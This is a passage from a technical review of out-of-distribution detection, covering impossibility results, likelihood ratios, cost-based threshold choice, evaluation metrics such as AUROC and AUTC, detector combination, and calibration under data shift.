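Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for any score that can give different inputs the same value, there is an OOD distribution against which the detector does no better than chance, even if the score uses the exact ID distribution. The proof constructs this OOD distribution by changing which inputs appear among those that share a score, while keeping the distribution of scores the same as for ID data.

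Every score that detects some OOD distributions misses others. For example, if the ID distribution is N(0, 1) and the OOD inputs are absolute values of draws from it, distance from 0 has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs, so using it as the score gives an AUROC of 0.5. Using the input itself as the score raises the AUROC to 0.75, because half of the ID inputs are negative and no OOD inputs are. But if the OOD distribution is N(0, 9), using the input itself gives an AUROC of 0.5, while distance from 0 works well.

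A detector can score inputs by their probability density, which is high where ID inputs are common, but density depends on how the data are represented. Le Lan and Dinh prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020) that an invertible change of representation can give the points almost any continuous pattern of densities. If ID inputs follow N(0, 1), for example, replacing each input with the share of ID inputs below it turns 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.9987. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and no longer distinguishes the input at 3 from any other, although the change loses no information.

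They also construct an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as outliers. But the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as many colour values as the white ones, so both have the same density. A density threshold set to flag the least likely pixels flags only the dark grey ones.

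The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because a change of representation multiplies the ID and OOD densities at a point by the same factor. The ratio at 3 in the first example is still 54.6. But Le Lan and Dinh note that using a ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Scoring by density alone also relies on such a guess, but implicitly, since it is equivalent to detecting uniform noise.

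A better model of the ID data can make detection worse. Li and colleagues give an example with N(0, 1) as the ID distribution and N(2, 1) as the OOD distribution. Ranking inputs by the correct ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far below 0 ranks inputs by their value, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in general when the two distributions overlap.

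Researchers disagree about whether the two distributions overlap in practice. Zhang and colleagues think they don't, at least for common image benchmarks, because nobody would expect to find a house number in CIFAR-10 however many images it contained. They attribute the failures of density models to estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight random noise in the images would make every image possible under both distributions.

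If the in-distribution and OOD distributions don't overlap, every input has a true outlier probability of 0 or 1, whatever the base rate. An estimate such as 0.3 then reflects the detector's limited information about the input. It can still be calibrated, because inputs with the same score may include both in-distribution and OOD inputs, but the calibrated value depends on the base rate and on which OOD inputs share that score.

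*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that no method can learn the best possible detector from ID data for all pairs of ID and OOD distributions, even with unlimited data. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. If ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(4, 1), the cutoff that makes the fewest errors is 2 when 50% of inputs are OOD but 3.15 when 1% are. A method that sees only ID data returns the same cutoff in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

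Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, because ID data don't show exactly where the ID region ends. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend the impossibility results to AUROC, so an unknown OOD distribution is a problem for rankings as well as probabilities. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a universal detector.

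These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but a detector can still succeed in particular cases. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirm that a lack of overlap between ID and OOD inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, but show that stronger assumptions are. If every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from the region where ID inputs occur, a detector can safely accept any input within τ of an ID example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all ID inputs. Smooth probability densities can also make detection learnable when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have such properties, which would explain why detectors work on benchmarks. An engineer who relies on these properties is again making an assumption about the OOD inputs.

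### Estimating the probability from unlabelled inputs

A deployed detector receives OOD inputs, even if nobody labels them. This gives engineers a way around the missing OOD distribution. Rewriting Bayes' rule for the probability that an input is ID gives

P(ID | s) = (1 − π) × p(s | ID) / p(s)

where p(s) is the density of the score s among all deployed inputs. Held-out ID inputs provide p(s | ID), and the unlabelled inputs provide p(s). The base rate π is still unknown, but 1 − π can't exceed 1, so the ratio of the two densities is an upper limit on the probability that the input is ID.

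Suppose 0.5% of held-out ID scores but 2% of deployed scores fall in one bin. ID inputs can account for at most a quarter of the deployed inputs there, so at least 75% are OOD. If 10% of all deployed inputs are known to be OOD, the estimate for the bin is 77.5%.

The calculation assumes that ID inputs score the same way in deployment as in the held-out data. If a harmless change has raised the share of ID inputs that fall in the bin from 0.5% to 1.5%, up to three-quarters of the inputs there could be ID. The unlabelled scores would look the same in either case.

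It also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 held-out and 10,000 deployed inputs, the bin contains about 50 held-out inputs and 200 deployed ones. Because these counts vary by chance, the limit of 25% could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 34%.

The method can distinguish the three cases in the first example. At a base rate of 1%, the density of deployed inputs at 3 is 1.54 times the ID density if OOD inputs follow N(4, 1), 1.17 times if they follow N(0, 9), and 0.99 times if they follow N(−4, 1). Even if the base rate is unknown, a ratio of 1.54 means that an input at 3 has at least a 35% chance of being OOD, close to the true 36%. But inputs near 3 are rare. In the first case, with 10,000 inputs in each group, about nine held-out and 14 deployed inputs would lie between 2.9 and 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million in each group, the counts would be about 900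 and 1,370.

The local false discovery rate is the probability that a case with a given score is ordinary. It refers to cases with about the same score, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls a rate for a whole batch. Efron applied it to 6,033 genes from a comparison of 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Each gene had a z-value, which follows N(0, 1) if the groups don't differ. Seventeen genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, and about 2.7 genes without a difference would be expected in that range. The estimated rate is 2.7/17, or 16%, so each of these genes has about an 84% chance of reflecting a real difference.

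Efron used 93% as the share of genes without a difference. Using 100% would raise the estimate only from 16% to 17%, so the exact base rate matters little when true differences are rare. The method of estimating the density of all scores mattered more, since fitting a smooth curve to the whole histogram gave 24% for the same genes. If 93% was right, about 420 genes should have differed, but only 51 had a local rate of at most 20%. Most of the other differing genes had z-values at which genes without a difference were more common.

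*Comment* (2008), a response to Efron's paper, calls the local rate, rather than the p-value, fundamental for testing many cases at once. In *Rejoinder* (2008), Efron accepts using the batch rate to choose a list of cases and then the local rate to show how certain each one is.

Unlabelled data can also improve the detector itself. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, propose training a classifier to separate known ID inputs from unlabelled deployed inputs, as if all the deployed ones were OOD. This works because

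p(x) / p(x | ID) = (1 − π) + π × L(x)

where L(x) is the likelihood ratio of OOD to ID. The left side rises whenever L(x) rises, so both rank inputs in the same order. With enough data, the classifier therefore learns the best ranking for whatever OOD inputs are present, without needing to know the base rate. It can even find OOD inputs in regions where ID inputs are common, because the deployed inputs will be more concentrated there than the ID data predict.

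This is harder when OOD inputs are rare. Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound in which the classifier's shortfall in separating the two samples can grow by a factor of 1/π when it is used to detect OOD inputs, where π is the base rate of OOD inputs. At a base rate of 1%, the shortfall can become 100 times as large. A new kind of input that has appeared only once would produce no visible excess.

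Ranking inputs doesn't require the base rate, but calculating an exact probability does, and unlabelled data may not be enough to determine it. Suppose 5% of deployed inputs look unlike any ID input. The base rate could be 5%, or it could be 10% with half of the OOD inputs looking exactly like ID inputs. The unlabelled data would be the same in both cases. The outlier probability in the bin from the earlier example would be 76% or 77.5%, so the ambiguity hardly matters there, but the probability for an ordinary-looking input would be 0% or about 5%. Blanchard and colleagues need an extra condition on the OOD distribution to determine the base rate.

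### Ranking, false alarms and probability in gravitational-wave catalogs

Catalogs of gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes, report three numbers for a candidate signal. Noise corresponds to the ID inputs and real signals to the OOD inputs. The ranking statistic orders candidates by how much they look like signals, using models of real signals. The false-alarm rate is how often noise alone would produce a candidate ranked at least as high. Researchers can estimate it by shifting one detector's recordings in time relative to the other's, so that real signals no longer line up. This assumes that the shifted data represent ordinary noise. The probability of astrophysical origin also depends on the expected rate of real signals. If noise produces two candidates a year with about the same ranking statistic and real signals produce six, the probability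 is 75%. If the candidate's masses suggest a type of collision that is ten times rarer, the probability falls to 23%, although the ranking statistic and the false-alarm rate are the same. Astronomers can estimate these rates partly from the candidates, but they must also assume how the masses and other properties of the sources are distributed, so two analyses can give the same candidate different probabilities.

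## Whether a ranking is enough to act on

An outlier probability depends on assumptions about the OOD inputs, so it is worth estimating only if it would change what the user does. That depends on how harmful false alarms and missed outliers are, and on what data the user has for setting a threshold.

### The cost rule

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FA, for example a reviewer's time, and accepting an OOD input costs C_miss. If an input has probability p of being OOD, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and accepting it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

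p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. For the detector that flags 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs, the costs per 100,000 inputs are as follows, with a false alarm costing 1:

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged input is OOD | Cost of acting on alarms | Cost of accepting everything | Cost of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
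| 50% | 94.7% | 252,500 | 2,500,000 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 9,950 | 50,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 5,495 | 5,000 | 99,900 |

At a base rate of 1%, acting on the alarms has by far the lowest expected loss, although most alarms are false. At 0.1%, an alarm raises the probability that an input is OOD to only 1.8%, just below the cut-off, so ignoring the detector has a slightly lower expected loss. At 50%, even an unflagged input has a 9.5% chance of being OOD, so the operator should flag every input. With this probability cut-off, the alarms are useful only for base rates between about 0.11% and 16%.

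If the operator can see the scores behind the alarms, a stricter threshold may still be worthwhile at 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the cost rule is equivalent to flagging an input when

L(s) > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

To justify acting on an input, its likelihood ratio must exceed about 2 if the base rate of outliers is 1%, and about 20 if it is 0.1%. A ranking shows which inputs have the highest ratios, but not which ones exceed either threshold.

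Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a more general rule that includes the model's errors on ID inputs. It rejects an input when

r(x) + C_miss × [π / (1 − π)] × L(x) > C_FA

Here r(x) is the expected cost of the model's prediction if the input is ID. When r(x) is 0, this is the cost rule above. If r(x) is half the cost of a false alarm, the cut-off for the outlier probability falls from about 2% to 1%, because rejecting the input may also prevent an ordinary error. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule whose constants depend on the cost of a miss, the share of inputs the system may reject and the share of ID inputs.

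### When the order is enough

A reviewer with a fixed daily quota and an engineer with labelled data that match deployment both need only the order of the scores. The engineer sorts the labelled inputs by score, adds up the losses from misses and false alarms at each threshold, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. Both would make the same decisions if the scores were replaced with their ranks.

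Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) support acting on a ranking alone with a proof in *Threshold Choice Methods*. If a user always finds the best threshold for the current costs, the average loss over all cost ratios depends only on a refinement term of the Brier score, so calibration makes no difference. They call this an unrealistic bound because it assumes a perfect choice of threshold every time.

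The engineer can repeat the search with the same labelled data if the costs change, and can reweight the two groups if the base rate changes. But this works because the labels provide information about outlier probability that the ranking lacks. At the threshold with the lowest total cost, flagging the next input down the list would cost about as much as accepting it. The search has therefore found the score at which the outlier probability equals the cut-off, which amounts to calibrating the detector at that one score.

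### When the order is not enough

Someone who receives only a ranking can't adjust it to new base rates or to changes in how harmful misses and false alarms are. This is a particular problem when the harm differs between inputs. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm for one patient's scan but only five times as bad for another's, the cut-offs for flagging the scans are outlier probabilities of 2% and 17%. An outlier probability of 10% is then a reason to flag the first scan but not the second.

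Combining the score with other evidence also requires more than a rank. Suppose an input has an outlier probability of 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. The camera then reports a fault, which happens ten times as often with OOD inputs as with ID inputs. If the fault report and the score are independent within each group, the odds become 10 to 9 and the probability 53%. Knowing only that the input's score was in the day's top 5% would not be enough for this calculation.

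Franc and colleagues show that the best policy depends on the base rate if a risk limit applies to the mix of accepted inputs, but not if the limits are a minimum share of ID inputs accepted and a maximum share of OOD inputs accepted. With the detector above, about 0.1% of accepted inputs are OOD at a base rate of 1%, but about 1.2% are at a base rate of 10%. The same detector and threshold would therefore meet a rule that at most 1% of accepted inputs may be OOD at the lower base rate, but break it at the higher one.

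### The better model can depend on the threshold method

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models on a general two-class problem. Model A, a naive Bayes classifier, ranks better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67. Model B, a decision tree, has the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.33. Their average losses over all cost ratios depend on how the user sets the threshold:

| Threshold method | Average loss, model A | Average loss, model B |
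|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cut-off from the cost rule | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Set so that the share of inputs accepted equals that cut-off | 0.188 | 0.248 |

A user who treats the outputs as probabilities and applies the cost rule should choose B. A user who relies only on the order should choose A, which then has the lowest loss in the table. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that the average loss in the second row is the Brier score, and that the loss in the third falls linearly as AUROC rises. The two metrics therefore suit different ways of using the scores.

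The low loss of 0.188 shows that a good ranking can be more useful than better probabilities from a weaker model. If labelled data are available, the user can get both by recalibrating A on matching data. The cost rule would then do at least as well as the method in the last row, because it would give the best threshold for each cost ratio.

### Equal AUROC, different sensitivity to the threshold

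Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that AUROC doesn't show how much a small change in the threshold matters. They simulated three groups of detectors, nine in total, with the same AUROC within each group. In the group with an AUROC of 95.5%, one detector gave almost every input a score near 0, averaging 0.01 for ID inputs and 0.14 for OOD inputs. A threshold set slightly too low would flag many ID inputs, and one set slightly too high would miss many OOD inputs. Another detector in the group averaged 0.17 for ID inputs and 0.80 for OOD inputs, which left more room for error in setting the threshold.

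They propose a measure for scores between 0 and 1, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the false-alarm rate and the share of missed OOD inputs across all thresholds from 0 to 1, so lower is better. The two detectors had an AUTC of 43.2% and 18.8%. Even among the detectors with a perfect AUROC, AUTC ranged from 5.2% to 42.7%.

AUTC turns out to depend only on two averages. The area under the false-alarm curve is the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve is 1 minus the average OOD score, so

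AUTC = ½ × [1 − (average OOD score − average ID score)]

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had derived the same expression as the expected loss with a randomly drawn threshold. Kriegel and colleagues also used this expression as the error when comparing conversions such as Gaussian scaling.

AUTC therefore doesn't measure calibration, and can improve when calibration gets worse. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. A detector gives half of the inputs an outlier probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and these probabilities are correct. Its AUTC is 0.42. Replacing 0.3 with 0 and 0.7 with 1 improves the AUTC to 0.30, although every stated probability is now wrong by 0.3. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC may be unsuitable for users who want calibrated scores, and that transforming the scores changes it.

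AUTC doesn't fully capture the spread of scores either, since it ignores how they vary around each average. A wide gap between the averages also matters little to an engineer who sets the threshold from held-out ID scores, because stretching the scores widens the gap but, as with FPR95, doesn't change which inputs the detector flags.

The paper's test of two real detectors illustrates this. ODIN adjusts the softmax score with a temperature and small changes to the input, while SNGP uses a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. Both had CIFAR-10 as ID data, and the last two columns use a threshold that flags 5% of ID images:

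| OOD images | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | OOD missed, ODIN | OOD missed, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 97.4% | 33.6% | 26.4% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 97.9% | 99.1% | 35.2% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| House numbers | 89.9% | 99.1% | 40.4% | 18.3% | 50.9% | 5.0% |

In all three comparisons, the detector with the better AUROC missed fewer OOD images. SNGP had the better AUTC on TinyImageNet but missed more than three times as many OOD images as ODIN. This is a small number of comparisons, but they give no reason to prefer AUTC when thresholds are set this way.

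Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, while a deployed detector needs one that works for all of them. When they chose ODIN's threshold using CIFAR-100 as sample OOD data, the share of house-number images it missed fell from 50.9% to 17.0%, but its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 19.6%.

### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

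*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) criticises benchmarks for assuming that engineers have OOD data for tuning. Such data can be costly or sensitive, and may not cover the inputs the detector later receives. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters for monitors that try to reject a network's wrong predictions.

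They built 24 monitors from three image datasets, two network architectures and four scores: softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box. Each monitor faced nine threats, consisting of three sets of new classes, three kinds of image change and three adversarial attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of data:

- ID images only
- ID images and examples of the threat
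- ID images and the eight other threats
- ID images and all nine threats

They also used two measures to choose the best threshold. One was the F-measure, after balancing the numbers of right and wrong predictions. The other was the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. This gave 1,728 outcomes in total.

Thresholds tuned on ID images and examples of the actual threat ranked best. Adding examples of the eight other threats made them worse, and once those were in the tuning data, including the actual threat made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that the other threats diluted the examples of the actual one. When the threat is unknown, they recommend tuning on ID images alone with the g-mean. These comparisons use average ranks, so they show which method tended to do better but not by how much.

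One case shows how large the effect can be. The monitor used the Mahalanobis score for CIFAR-10, and the threat was FGSM, a simple adversarial attack. Dang and colleagues picked this case because the results varied most, among monitors with an AUROC above 0.8. The AUROC was 0.848 throughout. About a quarter of the predictions were wrong, which gives these approximate costs per 1,000 predictions, with a false alarm costing 1:

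| Tuning data and measure | Errors caught | Correct predictions accepted | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID only, F-measure | 97.1% | 54.9% | 340 | 700 |
| ID and FGSM, g-mean | 87.9% | 71.3% | 250 | 1,700 |
| ID and other threats, g-mean | 61.3% | 84.3% | 210 | 5,000 |

The threshold tuned with knowledge of the attack had the best g-mean, but it didn't have the lowest cost at either cost ratio. Neither the g-mean nor the F-measure includes the cost of a miss, so an engineer who knows the costs should choose the threshold that minimises the total cost.

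### Combining detectors

Different detectors notice different things, so combining them can improve a ranking. But averaging raw scores gives the most weight to whichever detector has the widest scale. Suppose detector A's ID scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while detector B's have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 40:

| Input | Score from A | Score from B | Average of raw scores | Sum of standardised scores |
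|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 310 | 155.2 | 6 + 0.25 = 6.25 |
| Second | 0.1 | 340 | 170.05 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The average ranks the second input higher, although that input is ordinary for A and only slightly unusual for B. Standardising each score by its in-distribution mean and standard deviation lets A's strong signal affect the ranking.

Scores from a single network can need a similar correction. *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021), an image detector unrelated to the materials-science study of the same name, computes the energy score at one of five depths in its network, using earlier layers for simpler images. ID scores differed between depths, so one threshold didn't suit them all. Subtracting the average ID score at each depth raised AUROC from 90.7% to 91.3% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and from 84.3% to 85.1% with CIFAR-100.

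Shin and Kim standardise scores on correctly classified ID images and add their new signal with a fixed weight of 0.5. The signal measures how far an image lies from the average of its predicted class along the 16 feature directions most active for that class. Adding it raised AUROC on near OOD images in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks, and weak detectors gained most. With one network, AUROC rose from 62.4% to 73.3% for the energy score but only from 79.9% to 81.1% for the strong detector MDS++. On far OOD images, the AUROC of MDS++ fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. Adding an existing detector instead helped less on average, so the gains don't come only from combining two scores.

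Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, combine up to four of 28 detectors without simply adding their scores. One method is a majority vote, with each detector's threshold set to the same false-alarm rate. Another uses the share of held-out ID inputs that score no higher than the new input on every detector. It can estimate this share by counting or with a copula, a function that models how the scores vary together. A fourth method extends quantiles to several scores at once. Some AUROC results:

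| ID dataset and OOD group | Best single detector | Best pair, majority vote | Up to four detectors, copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8% | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0% | 94.2% | 95.8% |

The largest gain with any method was 4.5 points, for near OOD images on ImageNet-200, but some pairs did slightly worse than the best single detector. Once the detectors are chosen, the methods need only ID data. For these results, however, the researchers chose the detectors using half of the same OOD datasets that supplied the test images. When they used unrelated images instead, they still found many combinations that improved on the single detectors.

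### Why a common scale is still not a probability

Shin and Kim call a score "calibrated" once they have standardised it so that its ID values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The false-alarm rate at a given standardised score still depends on the distribution of ID scores. About 0.13% of ID inputs score 3 or higher if the distribution is normal, but 1.8% do if it is exponential. Conformal p-values would control the false-alarm rate, but neither they nor standardised scores are outlier probabilities.

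A combined probability also depends on how correlated the detectors' errors are. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and two detectors each flag 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. If their errors are independent within each group, an input flagged by both has a likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 = 324 and a 77% probability of being OOD. If one detector copies the other, the second flag adds no information, and the probability stays at the 15.4% given by a single flag.

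The best weights depend on the OOD inputs too. Suppose two standardised scores, a and b, are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. OOD inputs average 3 on the first score and 1 on the second. The likelihood ratio is then

L = exp(3a + b − 5)

Adding the scores with equal weights ranks an input with a = 2 and b = 1 the same as one with a = 1 and b = 2. But their likelihood ratios are 7.4 and 1, so at a base rate of 1%, their outlier probabilities are 7% and 1%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag the first input and accept the second.

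## Whether calibration survives a change in the data

Engineers choose thresholds and fit probabilities on data they collect before deployment. Once the detector is in use, OOD inputs can become more or less common, new kinds can appear, and the ID inputs can drift, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner.

Suppose ID scores follow N(0, 1), OOD scores follow N(3, 1), and 1% of inputs are OOD. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of ID inputs. The monitored model is wrong on every OOD input and on 10% of the flagged ID inputs. Changing one thing at a time gives:

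| Change | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged input is OOD | Chance that the model is wrong on a flagged input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 5.0% | 16% | 24% |
| Base rate rises to 10% | 98.3% | 5.0% | 67% | 70% |
| New OOD inputs score N(1, 1) | 76.0% | 5.0% | 5% | 14% |
| ID scores drift to N(0.5, 1) | 96.1% | 12.6% | 7% | 16% |

A new base rate of outliers changes the outlier probability and the failure probability, but not the ranking. An engineer who knows the new rate can correct the outlier probability with Bayes' rule, but correcting the failure probability also requires knowing how often the model fails on outliers and on inliers.

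When a new kind of OOD input appears, only the false-alarm rate stays the same, because it depends on ID inputs alone. Drift in the ID inputs changes all four numbers. The last row probably understates the harm, because its numbers are based on the assumption that the model makes no more errors on the drifted inputs than it made before the drift.

Drift can also spoil a threshold without affecting the ranking. If a dirty lens raises every ID and OOD score by 1, the AUROC stays at 98.3%, but the threshold now flags 26% of ID inputs.

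Whether a change counts as ID drift depends on which inputs the detector is meant to accept. Pictures of known classes from a new camera are drifted ID inputs if the detector is meant to flag new classes, but OOD inputs if it is meant to flag new cameras.

*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose scores change scale between domains, though OOD inputs still tend to score higher than ID inputs. The detector uses one image model, trained on a single dataset, and compares each new image with about 100 ID images from the new domain. It standardises the score using those ID images, so that the same threshold can be used in every domain. The average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets was 93.7%, but the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was only 54.7%. Standardising can't change the AUROC within a domain, so these results don't test whether the shared threshold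 works.

### A text classifier on a new kind of text

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found a large gap between ranking and probabilities on shifted data. Their system is a content classifier, not an OOD detector. It gives each Polish text five separate probabilities, one for each kind of harmful content. Most of its training texts were statements, but the 520 test texts were commands telling an AI system to produce something harmful. One version of the classifier gave these results, where the last two columns cover only texts that belong to the category:

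| Category | Test texts in the category | AUROC on test texts | Average probability, test texts | Average probability, validation texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 31 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 18 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Hate | 43 | 0.86 | 0.55 | not given |
| Crime | 505 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Vulgarity | 4 | 0.49 | 0.13 | not given |

For self-harm and sexual content, the classifier still ranked texts well, but the probabilities it gave to true positives fell to about a third or a quarter of their former level. The positives themselves must have been different, because a change in the base rate alone wouldn't change the average probability they receive.

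The fall alone doesn't prove that the new probabilities were miscalibrated. Only 18 of the 520 test texts were sexual, so a calibrated classifier could give those 18 an average of 0.21 if it found them hard to tell from the rest. The evidence of miscalibration is much stronger for crime, because about 97% of the test texts belonged to that category but got an average probability of 0.19. Even if the other 15 texts all got a probability of 1, the calibration error for crime would be at least 0.76. However, the ranking for crime was also mediocre, and 15 negatives are too few to measure it well.

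Recalibrating on the old kind of text barely helped. With a threshold of 0.5, the F-measure averaged over the categories was 0.18. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, both fitted to the validation texts, raised it only to 0.22. Choosing thresholds on the test texts raised it to 0.60, which is optimistic but shows that the ranking still contained useful information.

Górski and colleagues report more success with temperature scaling. For a later version of the classifier, they fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category on 172 of the new texts and tested them on the other 348. The F-measure was 0.49 without adjustment, 0.60 with new thresholds and 0.70 with both. They conclude that temperature scaling transfers and the other two methods do not, but the comparison is unequal because temperature scaling was the only one of the three methods they fitted to the new kind of text.

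The extra gain from the temperatures is also puzzling, because dividing one category's logits by a positive constant keeps the texts in the same order. A threshold could have made the same selection without the temperature. The gain may come from the threshold search, since all the reported thresholds are multiples of 0.025. On the full test set, temperature scaling improved the average Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 but worsened the calibration error from 0.092 to 0.107.

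The new texts were also flawed as calibration data because they included no safe text. The fitted threshold for crime was 0.025, at which the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Refitting on a balanced set of the old kind of text lowered the false-alarm rate on safe text to 5.5%, but it also lowered the F-measure on the harmful commands from 0.70 to 0.50. An engineer who recalibrates an OOD detector after a change in the data likewise needs recent examples of both in-distribution and OOD inputs.

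### A robot monitor on new tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that predicts failures instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The monitor reads the internal values of a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. At each step it computes a failure score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. A false alarm here is an alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded.

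The engineer sets a maximum false-alarm rate, α, and a minimum share of failures, β, that the monitor must catch before they happen. The method accepts a threshold only if a statistical test on the calibration data gives strong evidence that it meets both targets. For example, with 80 successful calibration attempts and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold would normally need to raise no more than six false alarms, or 7.5%. If no threshold passes, the method returns none. If it returns one, that threshold meets both targets with a probability of at least 90%, provided that new attempts are exchangeable with the calibration attempts.

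The two targets also give a lower bound on the chance that an alarm is a true failure. If a share π of attempts fail, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α]

About 58% of the attempts in the simulated test failed, so with α = 20% and β = 35%, the lower bound is about 71%. If only 5% of attempts failed, the lower bound at the same threshold would be 8%.

Podolinsky and colleagues tried seven false-alarm targets in 14 runs. Each run held out some tasks as "unseen", such as every task that needed a particular skill. For each false-alarm target, they used the highest detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs:

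| False-alarm target | Detection target | Runs certified | Lower bound on true alarms | Unseen tasks: false-alarm target met | Unseen tasks: detection target met | Unseen tasks: bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 58% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 71% | 57% | 100% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 66% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
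| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 67% | 86% | 57% | 100% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 66% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 64% | 40% | 90% | 70% |

The last three columns give shares of the certified runs. On new attempts at tasks in the calibration data, both targets and the bound held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target often failed, especially when it was loose. The bound on true alarms held more often, partly because it is conservative. At the 20% target, it guaranteed that 71% of alarms would be true, and on average 90% were true on tasks in the calibration data and 81% on unseen tasks.

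An ordinary conformal threshold, which limits only false alarms, met targets from 15% to 50% in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% of runs on unseen ones. The certified thresholds differ partly because they are more cautious. A conformal threshold controls the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets, so some runs should exceed the target. At the 20% target, the certified thresholds had an average false-alarm rate of 10% on familiar tasks, while the conformal ones had 19%. On unseen tasks, the certified thresholds caught 37% of failures in time, compared with 62% for the conformal ones. The certified averages exclude runs in which the method abstained, and those runs may have been harder.

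The share of failures also differed between familiar and unseen tasks, which affects the bound through π. Podolinsky and colleagues write that using the unseen tasks' own share removes most of the misses. Their results support this at the 40% target, where the bound then held in every certified run. At the 50% target, however, the share of runs in which it held fell from 70% to 60%, so a wrong base rate doesn't explain all the misses.

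Ranking also got worse on unseen tasks. The share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%, was about 67% or 68% on familiar tasks and between 39% and 47% on the three kinds of unseen task. There were only 14 runs, and six of them reused the same unseen tasks in groups of three, so the percentages show a trend rather than precise rates.

### Weighting the calibration data

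If only the ID inputs have drifted, an engineer may be able to restore the false-alarm rate without collecting a new calibration set. Weighted conformal methods give more weight to held-out inputs that resemble the new ID inputs. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = density of x among new ID inputs / density of x among old ID inputs

*ConfHit* (2026) gives the formula for the weighted p-value. For scores where high means OOD, it becomes

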